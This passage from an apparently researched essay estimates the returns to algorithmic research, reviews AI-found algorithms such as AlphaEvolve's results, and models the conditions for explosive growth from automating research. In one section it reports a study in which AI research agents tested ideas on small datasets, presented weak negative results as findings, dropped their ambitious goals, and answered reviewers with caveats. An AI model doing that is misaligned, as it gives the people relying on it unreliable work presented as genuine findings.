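Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that hypothesis for US productivity from 1948 to 2014. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily that the 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ from β. If research has any effect at all, they estimate that r for the economy is about 0.25, slightly lower than the 0.32 implied by Bloom and co-authors' β of 3.1.

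### Other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, four fields for which they had only an average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers on each subject. Computer vision means recognising images. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and the measure of efficiency is how much practice it needs. SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a given number of trucks.

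The growth rates in the next table compound continuously, so 69% a year is a doubling and 110% a tripling. The growth in authors is each field's rate of progress divided by Erdil and colleagues' simple estimate of r. The last column gives their more careful estimates with 90% intervals.

| Field | Growth in efficiency | Growth in authors | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 92% | 64% | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
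| Reinforcement learning | 76% | 46% | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 35% | 8% | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 11% | 7% | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

Computer vision improved about eight times as fast as linear programming, but its number of authors also grew about nine times as fast, so the returns to research in the two fields may be similar. SAT solvers have the highest r even though they improved much more slowly than computer vision. Speed of progress in these fields is therefore a poor guide to where algorithms are easiest to find.

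These estimates each combine one observation with a broad initial guess, so they are much weaker than the estimate for chess. The estimate for SAT solvers is especially rough because it assumes that efficiency doubled every two years, based on a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Counting authors is also difficult in a new field, because a narrow definition of the field starts with very few people and makes research effort seem to grow faster.

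Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, gives the most weight to chess. It adds that software and hardware have improved at similar speeds, perhaps because better computers let people try more complex algorithms. If so, some of the progress these estimates attribute to researchers came from better computers.

Patent data suggest a lower return for AI. In Almeida and colleagues' second calibration, which relies partly on Igna and Venturini's data on European firms with AI patents, r is 0.71 for algorithms. But the stock of patents and computational efficiency are different measures. If efficiency rose 2% for every 1% rise in the stock of patents, r would be 1.4 when measured by efficiency.

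### Effort in AI laboratories

AI companies publish little about their research, so estimates for them rely on rough growth rates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses continuous annual growth rates of 110% for efficiency, 85% for research staff and 130% for computing power. If research effort includes only staff, r is 110/85, or about 1.3. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort and staff one third, total effort grew about 115% a year and r is just under 1.

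Changing the rate of progress changes r a great deal:

| Gain in efficiency per year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Ho argues that his 10-fold rate would make earlier estimates of r several times higher. He also argues that those estimates are already too high for another reason. If an old invention becomes more valuable as training runs get bigger, part of the gain comes from spending on training, so dividing the whole gain by research effort gives researchers too much credit. He considers the net effect unclear, which seems right. The correction for scale would be large if Gundlach and colleagues' results hold for the biggest models, but nobody has repeated their experiments at that size.

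Cunningham and colleagues also estimate r at about 1. They assume that efficiency triples each year and that research effort grows at the same rate, because staff and computing power have both grown about that fast. Their method, like Ho and Whitfill's, assumes balanced growth. In the chess data this assumption made the estimate of r almost three times too high, and research effort in AI has recently grown far faster than it did in chess.

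### Fast progress or fast-growing effort?

Davidson and colleagues compare algorithms with hardware by setting the growth of each stock beside the growth of research effort. The last row adds Erdil and colleagues' figures for the US economy:

| Stock | Growth of the stock | Growth of research effort | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | 110% | 110% | 1 |
| Hardware quality | 37% | 7% | 5.3 |
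| US productivity | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.27 |

Algorithms improved about three times as fast as hardware, but research effort on algorithms grew about 16 times as fast as research effort on hardware. A 1% rise in research effort went with a rise of about 5% in hardware quality but only 1% in algorithmic efficiency, so by this measure hardware was easier to improve.

Davidson and colleagues calculated the 110% growth in effort in the first row by assuming that r was 1, so that row can't be used to show that r is 1.

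Headcounts provide a separate check on the assumed growth rate of 110%. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. A typical figure for these laboratories is 140% a year, which multiplies staff by 2.4. The assumed 110% is a continuous rate, which would multiply staff by three over a year. Expressed as a continuous rate, the typical headcount growth is about 88% a year, which is somewhat slower than the assumption and gives an r of about 1.25.

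Headcounts are an imperfect measure too, since they include people who sell products or run the offices. They also leave out spending on computers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of this money pays for serving customers, so these figures overstate spending on research, but effort has clearly surged along with progress.

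Algorithms and hardware are fairly easy to compare, because halving the computation a task needs saves as many chips as doubling the speed of each chip. The conclusion that hardware had the higher returns is therefore reasonably safe. It would hold even if efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, since r for algorithms would then be about 2. Comparing algorithms, with an r of about 1, to the whole economy, with an r of 0.27, is harder because doubling productivity is worth far more than halving the cost of computation.

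If λ is 1, an r of 1 for algorithms means that β_S is also 1, well above the 0.4 in Almeida and colleagues' first scenario. With β_S at 1, their model gives long-run growth of 1.3% a year for algorithms instead of 5.2%. A β_S of 1 also means that progress in algorithms depends heavily on continued growth in research effort. No company can keep tripling its effort every year with human researchers, because after a decade the effort would be 59,000 times as large.

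Suppose research effort on both algorithms and hardware stopped growing tomorrow and stayed at its present level. With λ at 1 and the values of r in the table, the two stocks would then grow as follows:

| Years after effort stops growing | Growth of algorithms | Growth of hardware quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 110% | 37% |
| 1 | 52% | 35% |
| 5 | 17% | 27% |
| 10 | 9% | 22% |

Hardware would be improving faster than algorithms after little more than two years.

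## Whether AI makes algorithms easier to find

Nearly all of these rates describe algorithms that people found. AI might change them, because a computer can test many algorithms by itself. It can run a new sorting program on a million lists, confirm that each comes out in order and measure the time, all within seconds. A plant breeder testing new corn has to wait for a growing season, and a drug company has to wait for years of trials. An AI system whose suggestions work once in a thousand attempts can therefore be very useful for sorting programs but useless for drugs, unless researchers can rule out the 999 failures without trials.

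However, some algorithms are expensive to test. A new way of training language models may show its full benefit only in a very large training run, as the transformer did, and few companies can afford many such runs.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. A person first supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and a second program that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

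1. It picks an earlier program from its database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The model proposes a change to the code, usually replacing only some of the lines.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the change and runs the new program through tests of increasing difficulty, dropping it if it does badly on the early ones.
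5. It adds promising programs to the database, where they can become the starting point for later attempts.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve uses a faster language model to explore many ideas and a more powerful one to produce deeper suggestions. A bad suggestion from either model does little harm because it gets a low score.

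The best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying them. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers with the schoolbook method and 49 with a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and the improved program found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

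Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves only 2%, but the saving compounds on larger matrices, because a program can divide them into a 4×4 grid of blocks and then divide each block the same way. A matrix with 4,096 rows allows six rounds of this, which saves about 12% of the multiplications.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the best known value went from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

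### The savings at Google

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and Google Cloud credits the rule with recovering 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the rule deals with machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, and so cannot use their other resources.

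AlphaEvolve also made one piece of the code for training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster. This cut total training time by only 1%, so that piece must have taken up about a twentieth of the total.

These savings are small compared with ordinary progress. If AI efficiency triples every year, it rises by 0.7% in a little over two days and by 1% in just over three. Tripling it in a year would take almost 160 separate gains of 0.7%. Although the scheduling rule adds little to S, it was surely worth finding because Google's computing bill is so large.

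People still do much of the work. In *AlphaEvolve*, a person defines the goal and the system works out how to achieve it. Defining the goal can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

### Later results from search systems

Feedbagel's *AlphaEvolve* summarises a 2026 update in which the AlphaEvolve team reports that the system found better cache policies in two days, work that had previously taken people months. A cache policy determines which data a computer keeps close at hand. The team also mentions an odd but efficient circuit design that Google built into its AI chips.

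Other groups can now run similar searches with the open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites work in which AlphaEvolve helped researchers prove limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including planning a round trip through many cities.

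The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives a rough idea of what AI contributes to training methods. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts four recent improvements that contestants made with the help of AI systems. People made some of the deeper improvements, such as Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training, which cut the training time by 21% in October 2024.

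The same article describes an AI system that beat the best human versions of one piece of chip code by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task said the system's strategy was similar to the best human ones "but executed better". That description seems to fit most results from search systems up to early 2026.

### The new algorithms of autumn 2026

Mathematicians write ω (omega) for the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work grows with the size of the matrices. With the schoolbook method, ω is 3, so doubling the number of rows multiplies the work by 8. If ω is 2.25, doubling the rows multiplies the work by about 4.8.

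Strassen lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.81, and by 1990 it was 2.376. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, lists five later records. A Google DeepMind AI system set the last of these in August 2026, lowering the bound to 2.371177. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 2.25, a reduction about 25 times as large as the total reduction from 1990 to August 2026.

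Also in October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster algorithms for two other famous problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and the new one about n^1.9992. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, asks for the shortest route between every two places on a map. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n places, and the new one about n^2.9995. Many computer scientists had assumed that neither exponent could be lowered, and had used that assumption to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too.

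Anthropic's model Claude discovered the key algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended. The algorithm modifies a 1982 method for multiplying matrices. The two computer scientists had tried similar modifications of other methods without success. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' view of discovery as a search through combinations of existing ideas, since the main ideas behind the algorithm had been available for over 40 years.

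How much computation do these results save? The table ignores constants, meaning any fixed overhead that multiplies the number of steps:

| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | Size of the problem | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix multiplication, August 2026 | 2.371339 | 2.371177 | 10,000 rows | 0.15% |
| Matrix multiplication, October 2026 | 2.371177 | 2.25 | 10,000 rows | 67% |
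| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1 billion numbers | 1.6% |
| APSP | 3 | 2.9995 | 1 million places | 0.7% |

The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the new 3SUM algorithm to halve the work, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms. Even the 1.6% figure overstates the improvement, because earlier researchers had already sped up the textbook method by factors that depend on the logarithm of n. Those speedups don't lower the exponent, but they can save more than 1.6% at any input size that fits in a computer.

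The 67% figure for matrix multiplication compares two methods that nobody uses because their constant factors are so large. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, expects no change in practical computing.

Another of OpenAI's October results is a new algorithm for deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, the problem that SAT solvers tackle. Trying every possibility takes about 2^n steps for n yes-or-no variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm multiplies the exponent n by log log n / √(log n), apart from constants. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, that factor is below 1 only for problems with more than 65,536 variables (leaving aside those with fewer than 16). At a million variables, the number of steps falls from 2^1,000,000 to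 about 2^967,000, which is still far too many to carry out. Existing solvers do well on many practical problems by exploiting their structure, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the new algorithm will never beat them.

Some of the most impressive algorithms ever found have so far added almost nothing to S, while a scheduling rule of little mathematical interest added 0.7% at Google. Counting discoveries would therefore give a very different estimate of what AI achieved in autumn 2026 than measuring efficiency would. The theoretical results may still lead to practical ones, as the fast Fourier transform did, but that would require further work on their constant factors.

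### A proved limit

In November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, so no algorithm can lower it further. The proof is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether all the items on a list are different, until the network was smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem.

The proof also shows that multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million. The schoolbook method uses a trillion, so no method can improve on it by more than a factor of 2,000 at that size. If efficiency tripled every year, starting from the schoolbook method, it would reach the limit in just under seven years.

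Maier cites an older proof that at least about 2.5 × n² multiplications are needed, which is 250 million for n = 10,000. The new proof only doubles that minimum, but it raises the minimum by a much larger factor for larger matrices, and it determines the exponent.

The Fourier transform now has a limit of the same kind. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports an OpenAI proof that the number of steps needed is close to n × √(log n), rather than n × log n. Ignoring constants, that is about 4.7 million steps for a million points, compared with 21 million for the fast Fourier transform and 1.1 trillion for the direct method. The best possible method is therefore about 17.8 doublings more efficient than the direct method, and the fast Fourier transform achieved 15.7 of those doublings in the 1960s.

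In growth models, by contrast, S rises without limit, because enough effort always brings another percentage gain. For matrix multiplication at a fixed size, the gains must eventually stop, so no constant β fits it. The same is true of the textbook families that already have the best possible algorithms.

This does not necessarily mean that S as a whole has a ceiling. The possible gain over the schoolbook method rises with the size of the matrices, from 2,000-fold at 10,000 rows to about 63,000-fold at a million. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) also points out that the proof covers only methods built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and that no such proof yet exists for circuits that work on individual bits.

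Programmers can also change the problem they are solving. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's algorithm is fast because it calculates only the entries of a matrix product that the problem requires. It takes fewer steps than there are entries in the full product, so no method that writes out every entry could match it. Similarly, a language model could work with approximate products, or with fewer of them. Nobody has proved a useful lower limit on the computation needed to train a model to a given ability.

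S therefore seems best understood as an average over many problems, most of which have their own limits. Modeling S with one equation means assuming that researchers find new problems, or new ways to avoid old ones, fast enough to replace those that are finished.

### Can AI do open-ended research?

Economists who study AI care most about algorithms that improve AI itself. Finding them often requires choosing what to test and recognising when an approach has failed, and the evidence on AI's ability to do these things is much less favourable.

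Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 to spend on a language model and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

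The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as findings. In both cases they abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats rather than changing the research. They finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

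Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are probably not due to a single badly designed agent.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let agents choose their own questions, and the agents produced five complete papers. AI reviewers rated these at or near the standard for a workshop but below that for a main conference, and gave them low scores for novelty and generality.

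AI can settle the exponent of matrix multiplication and yet fail at these tasks partly because proofs, unlike research plans, can be checked step by step.

Another reason is selection, because OpenAI's October release covered only problems the AI had solved. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. A system that solves 10% of such problems would fail on both of two chosen at random about 81% of the time, so failing on both of Kirgis and colleagues' questions would not be surprising. But human researchers had already answered those two questions, which should make them easier than problems that had stayed open for decades. The weakness in designing research therefore looks real, although newer models have since overtaken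 the ones used in these tests.

### More effort, a larger constant or a smaller β?

AI could help people find algorithms through any of the three changes described earlier: more research effort, a larger constant c or a smaller β.

Signs that AI is adding to research effort are easy to find. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the amount of text AI models produce per researcher at OpenAI more than doubled with GPT-5.6. AlphaEvolve is now on sale to any Google Cloud customer, according to Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google. But more text does not necessarily mean more ideas. If λ is 0.39, as Erdil and colleagues estimated for chess, doubling all research effort raises the flow of improvements by only about 31%.

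There is also good evidence of a larger c, at least for problems whose solutions can be scored reliably. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of suggestions from a language model, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can work on much longer programs. Each suggestion takes more computation, because the models are larger and the tests can take hours instead of minutes. But unless the computation per suggestion rose about a thousandfold, search became more productive. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did better with better language models, so c should keep rising as the models improve.

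How much AI raises c depends on what counts as effort. If an economist counts only people's work, every hour of AI work appears as a rise in c. If spending on computing also counts, c rises only when the same budget yields more algorithms. Finding cache policies in two days instead of months suggests a big increase in c under the first definition, but we can't tell whether c rose under the second without knowing the computing bill.

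Nobody has measured whether AI has lowered β. To estimate it, researchers would need several years of data on both progress and effort. Suppose efficiency is growing at a continuous rate of 110% a year, λ is 1 and effort stops rising. After one year, growth will have slowed to 52% (a 1.7-fold gain a year) if β is 1 and to 71% (a 2-fold gain) if β is 0.5. Current estimates of progress in AI range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold or more a year, so they would be too imprecise to detect this difference.

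Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would most like AI companies to publish, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Without at least the first two, researchers can only guess whether AI has changed β for algorithms.

One result hints at how β might fall. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could speed up many problems with a single algorithm because computer scientists had spent decades proving links between those problems. Researchers had used the links to argue that if one problem was hard, the others must be too, but the links also turn a fast algorithm for one into fast algorithms for the rest. If AI proves many more such links, each discovery will be useful in more places, and existing knowledge will help later research more than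 it does now. This is only a possibility for now, and the gains that spread in this case were very small.

### Will AI use up the easy finds?

AI could also make algorithms harder to find, by finding the easy ones sooner and leaving people with the difficult ones. Whether this would slow later progress depends on how many algorithms there are to find.

In the usual equation, the supply of new algorithms never runs out. If effort is constant, β and λ are 1, and efficiency initially grows 10% a year, growth slows to 5% after ten years. If AI makes research ten times as productive, growth starts at 100% and falls to about 9% after ten years. Growth is still higher than it would have been without AI, and it stays higher at every later date, but people living through the slowdown might well think that AI had exhausted the field.

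The result is different if the supply of improvements is limited. Suppose a problem allows 1,000 small improvements and people find ten a year, so the supply lasts a century. If AI finds 100 a year, the supply runs out after ten years, and for the next 90 there is less progress than there would have been without AI. Society is still better off because it gets the improvements earlier, but extending the trend of the first decade would greatly overestimate later progress. Single problems with proven limits are closer to this case, and so is Google's scheduling rule, which can never recover more than the resources that now go to waste.

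AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics suggest that some supplies are already low. On about 75% of the problems it only matched the best known answer, and Novikov and colleagues think that many of those answers can't be improved. It is harder to tell with OpenAI's open problems. The 90% or more that the AI did not solve may be much harder, or may just need more computing. Noam Brown of OpenAI made the second point in August 2026 about an earlier set of problems, some of which the AI had also failed to solve. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes him as saying that the company "didn't spend a lot on each problem". It would be useful to try the unsolved problems again on the same system with ten times the budget.

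The history of matrix multiplication shows that a field can look exhausted before it is. From 1990 to August 2026, each new record lowered the exponent ω only slightly, and a researcher who extended the trend would have concluded that little improvement was left. Two months later, ω fell by 0.12. Researchers had run out of easy discoveries using the methods they knew, but better methods remained to be found. AI can use up the discoveries within its reach while also extending that reach, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

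If AI is much better at problems that can be scored quickly and automatically, it will probably solve those first. The remaining problems will then be slower and more expensive to test on average, so research productivity will fall even if no individual problem has become harder. This would appear in the data as a higher β for algorithms, even while AI was finding them faster than ever.

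## Feedback between algorithms, hardware and the rest of research

Even if algorithms keep getting harder to find, progress in them can speed up when better algorithms lead to better chips and better chips lead to more research on algorithms. The two-sector model of Almeida and colleagues has no chips, and no production to pay for more research. Davidson and colleagues add both in their May 2026 model, which has separate stocks for algorithms (S), hardware quality (H, the computing power a dollar buys) and traditional ideas (A, which here exclude hardware design). The model also lets AI replace people instead of only helping them.

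### Two sectors that help each other

Start with algorithms and hardware alone, and hold the number of researchers constant:

growth rate of S = c_S × H^p × S^(−β_S)

growth rate of H = c_H × S^q × H^(−β_H)

The exponents p and q measure the spillovers. If p = 1, doubling the quality of hardware makes algorithm researchers twice as productive. Without spillovers, growth in both sectors would fade, because both β's are positive and the number of researchers isn't growing.

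Suppose H rises by 1%. That can support a rise in S of p/β_S percent before growing difficulty cancels the benefit. The rise in S in turn supports a rise in H of q/β_H times as much. If the second rise in H is bigger than the first, every round is bigger than the one before, and growth is explosive. The condition is:

p × q > β_S × β_H

The estimates for algorithms and chips are close to β_S = 1 and β_H = 0.2. With these values and p = 1, growth is explosive if q is above 0.2, meaning that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes chip researchers at least 15% more productive. If chips were as hard to improve as algorithms, with β_H = 1, a doubling of efficiency would have to double chip researchers' productivity. Explosive growth in both sectors is therefore much easier to reach if ideas stay easy to find in one of them.

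The stability condition in Almeida and colleagues' model is a special case in which the exponents p and q equal the two crowding parameters.

### Output that pays for more research

Better technology also raises output, and a richer economy can afford more research, which improves technology further. Without AI this loop is weak, because a company with more revenue can hire researchers away from other companies but cannot increase the total number of people. Companies can use extra revenue to add machines, so the loop gets stronger when machines do part of the research.

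Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives the condition for a single stock of ideas. Say that machines do a share f_A of research tasks, and that capital receives a share α (alpha) of the economy's income. A 1% rise in ideas eventually raises the stock of capital by σ/(1 − α) percent, and a 1% rise in capital eventually raises the stock of ideas by f_A/β_A percent. The product is the loop gain:

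loop gain = σ/(1 − α) × f_A/β_A

Growth is explosive when the loop gain is above 1. The division by 1 − α reflects a smaller loop between output and capital, inside the main one. With α at 0.4 and σ at 1, a 1% rise in ideas raises output by 1%, which allows 1% more capital. That capital raises output by another 0.4%, and so on. The total rise in output is 1%/0.6, or about 1.67%.

With β_A at 3.1, the loop gain is only 0.53 even if machines do all the research. Traditional ideas get harder to find too fast for this loop to produce explosive growth on its own. For growth to explode, capital would also have to do more than 68% of the work in producing goods, compared with about 40% now.

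Aghion and colleagues published a proof of this condition that contained an error. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and in December 2025 Jones obtained a shorter one from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The shorter proof also covers machines that wear out. Wear does not change the threshold, because once the stocks are large enough, the gains from feedback exceed the losses.

### AI as a labour force

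Davidson and colleagues connect the sectors through AI labour, the amount of work that AI systems can do:

AI labour = S × H × spending on computing

Suppose a company's computers can run 100 AI workers. If better algorithms halve the computation each worker needs, the same computers can run 200. If the company then replaces its chips with ones that give twice the computing power per dollar, it can run 400 for the same spending, or 800 if it doubles its spending. Increases in S, H and output therefore all raise the supply of AI labour, which can in turn help to raise all three.

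This way of counting workers predates the recent economics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. He notes that the model describes a growing number of workers rather than increasingly intelligent ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI companies could also use research to make their systems smarter. But more workers of the same ability may add little. Ho and Whitfill remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Davidson and colleagues avoid that problem by considering AI that can already do the relevant tasks as well as people.

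In each sector, AI does a share f of the tasks and people do the rest:

research effort = people^(1 − f) × AI labour^f

At f = 0.05, research effort rises by 3.5% when AI labour doubles and by 41% when AI labour increases a thousandfold. At f = 1, research effort rises in proportion to AI labour. The formula has no bottlenecks, because enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people in the remaining tasks.

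### The condition for an explosion

Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. In the long run, this has four effects:

- Output rises by f_Y percent, where f_Y is the automated share in producing goods and services. The economy can buy f_Y percent more computing.
- Algorithms improve by f_S × r_S percent.
- Hardware quality improves by f_H × r_H percent.
- Traditional ideas grow by f_A × r_A percent. This raises output, and so spending on computing, by f_A × r_A/(1 − α) percent.

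All four raise AI labour again. If they raise it by more than the original 1%, the next round is bigger still. Growth is therefore explosive when:

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1 − α) > 1

As before, each r is λ/β for its sector, and 1 − α is labour's share of income. Davidson and colleagues set r to 1 for algorithms, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for traditional ideas, with a labour share of 0.6. The next table gives each sector's contribution if AI does all the work in it:

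| Sector | Calculation | Contribution at full automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goods and services | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithms | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware | 5 | 5 |
| Traditional ideas | 0.32/0.6 | 0.53 |
| Total | | 7.53 |

Growth is explosive if the total exceeds 1, which happens when AI does more than 1/7.53, or about 13%, of the tasks in every sector.

The condition also solves most of the problem of comparing units. S and H have an effect only through AI labour, and doubling either doubles AI labour, while A has its effect through output. The main remaining problem is that chip density and computing power per dollar are not quite the same.

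### How much automation is enough

| Where AI does part of the work | Share of tasks needed |
| --- | --- |
| All four sectors | 13% |
| Algorithms and hardware | 17% |
| Hardware only | 20% |
| Algorithms only | 100%, exactly on the line |
| Traditional ideas only | Impossible |

If AI did all the research on algorithms and nothing else, the sum would be exactly 1, and algorithms would keep improving at a constant rate. Any automation elsewhere would then make growth explosive.

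Automation speeds up growth well before the threshold. Suppose the number of people grows steadily and AI does the same share f of the tasks in every sector. Long-run growth in output is then (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f) times what it would be without AI:

| Automated share in every sector | Long-run growth compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.5 times |
| 8% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 3.6 times |
| 12% | 9 times |
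| 13% | 42 times |

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the share that doubles growth at 8%. The formula gives about 7%, but the difference is too small to matter. Either way, growth doubles a little over halfway to the threshold, and most of the increase in growth comes in the last two or three percentage points before the threshold.

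Growth would not necessarily explode soon in an economy at 14%, just above the 13% threshold. Davidson and colleagues caution that an economy close to the threshold may take many decades to reach explosive growth. An economy at 12% would also take a very long time to reach nine times its former growth rate. The share of automated tasks is also hard to measure. The relevant share is the work that would expand with the supply of AI labour, and the model does not imply that older automation, such as computers doing tasks that clerks used to do, counts towards the 13%.

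### Why chips matter more than algorithms

If AI did no research on algorithms, the threshold for the other three sectors would rise only from 13% to 15%. If it did no research on hardware, the threshold would rise to 39%. In this model, hardware is the most important sector for an explosion.

According to the column, automating a chip-research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in goods production. The condition gives a ratio of five, since the contributions are 5 and 1. The ratio between chips and traditional research is closer to ten, at 9.4.

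The result depends heavily on the r of 5 for hardware. In *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”*, which comments on an earlier draft, Luk (2025) of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority identifies this number as the main reason for the low threshold. He calculates that with an r of 2 the threshold would be about 22%. Hardware on its own would then need 50% automation instead of 20%.

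An r of 2 is plausible because better chips also require increasingly expensive factories, and spending on those doesn't count as research. If the true effort behind better chips had grown 18% a year, instead of the 7% for research alone, r would be 2. Even then, hardware would contribute twice as much as algorithms. Luk also asks how stable r will be in future, which is a pressing question for chips because transistors cannot shrink forever.

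*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, gives rough odds that one feedback loop alone could keep AI progress accelerating: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The 50% is consistent with an r close to 1. The 65% seems low for a sector with an r of 5, and presumably reflects doubt about whether past returns will last. The 80% is harder to reconcile with the condition, under which full automation of goods production alone exactly reaches the threshold, as does full automation of algorithm research.

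Chips also take longer to improve than algorithms. A laboratory can run a new training program the day it is written, but a new chip has to go through design, testing and manufacture. The explosion condition leaves out these delays, so it gives no reason to expect the sector with the highest r to speed up first.

### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how fast an explosion would happen. In their scenario, AI does all the research on algorithms and 5% of the work in the other sectors. The sum in the condition is then 1 + 0.05 × 6.53, or about 1.33, and the simulation reaches infinity within six years. The six years start when AI has taken over research on algorithms, not today.

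A simpler version shows where the speed comes from. Keep spending on computing and the number of people constant, set λ to 1, and leave out traditional ideas. Start with algorithms growing at a continuous rate of 110% a year and hardware quality at 37%, as in recent data. The equations become:

growth rate of S = 110% × H

growth rate of H = 37% × S^0.05 × H^(−0.15)

The growth rate of algorithms no longer depends on S. Better algorithms add AI researchers exactly as fast as they make further progress harder, so the acceleration has to come from better chips. Algorithms then help improve the chips, but only a little.

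| Years since AI took over algorithm research | Growth of algorithms | Growth of hardware quality | Total gain in algorithmic efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 110% | 37% | None |
| 3 | 350% | 42% | 460-fold |
| 5 | 960% | 65% | 54-million-fold |
| 6 | 2,250% | 118% | 100-trillion-fold |

The solution to the equations reaches infinity after about seven years. If spending on computing rises with output, and AI does 5% of the work in producing that output, the time falls to about five years. The published figure of six years is therefore reasonable given the model's assumptions.

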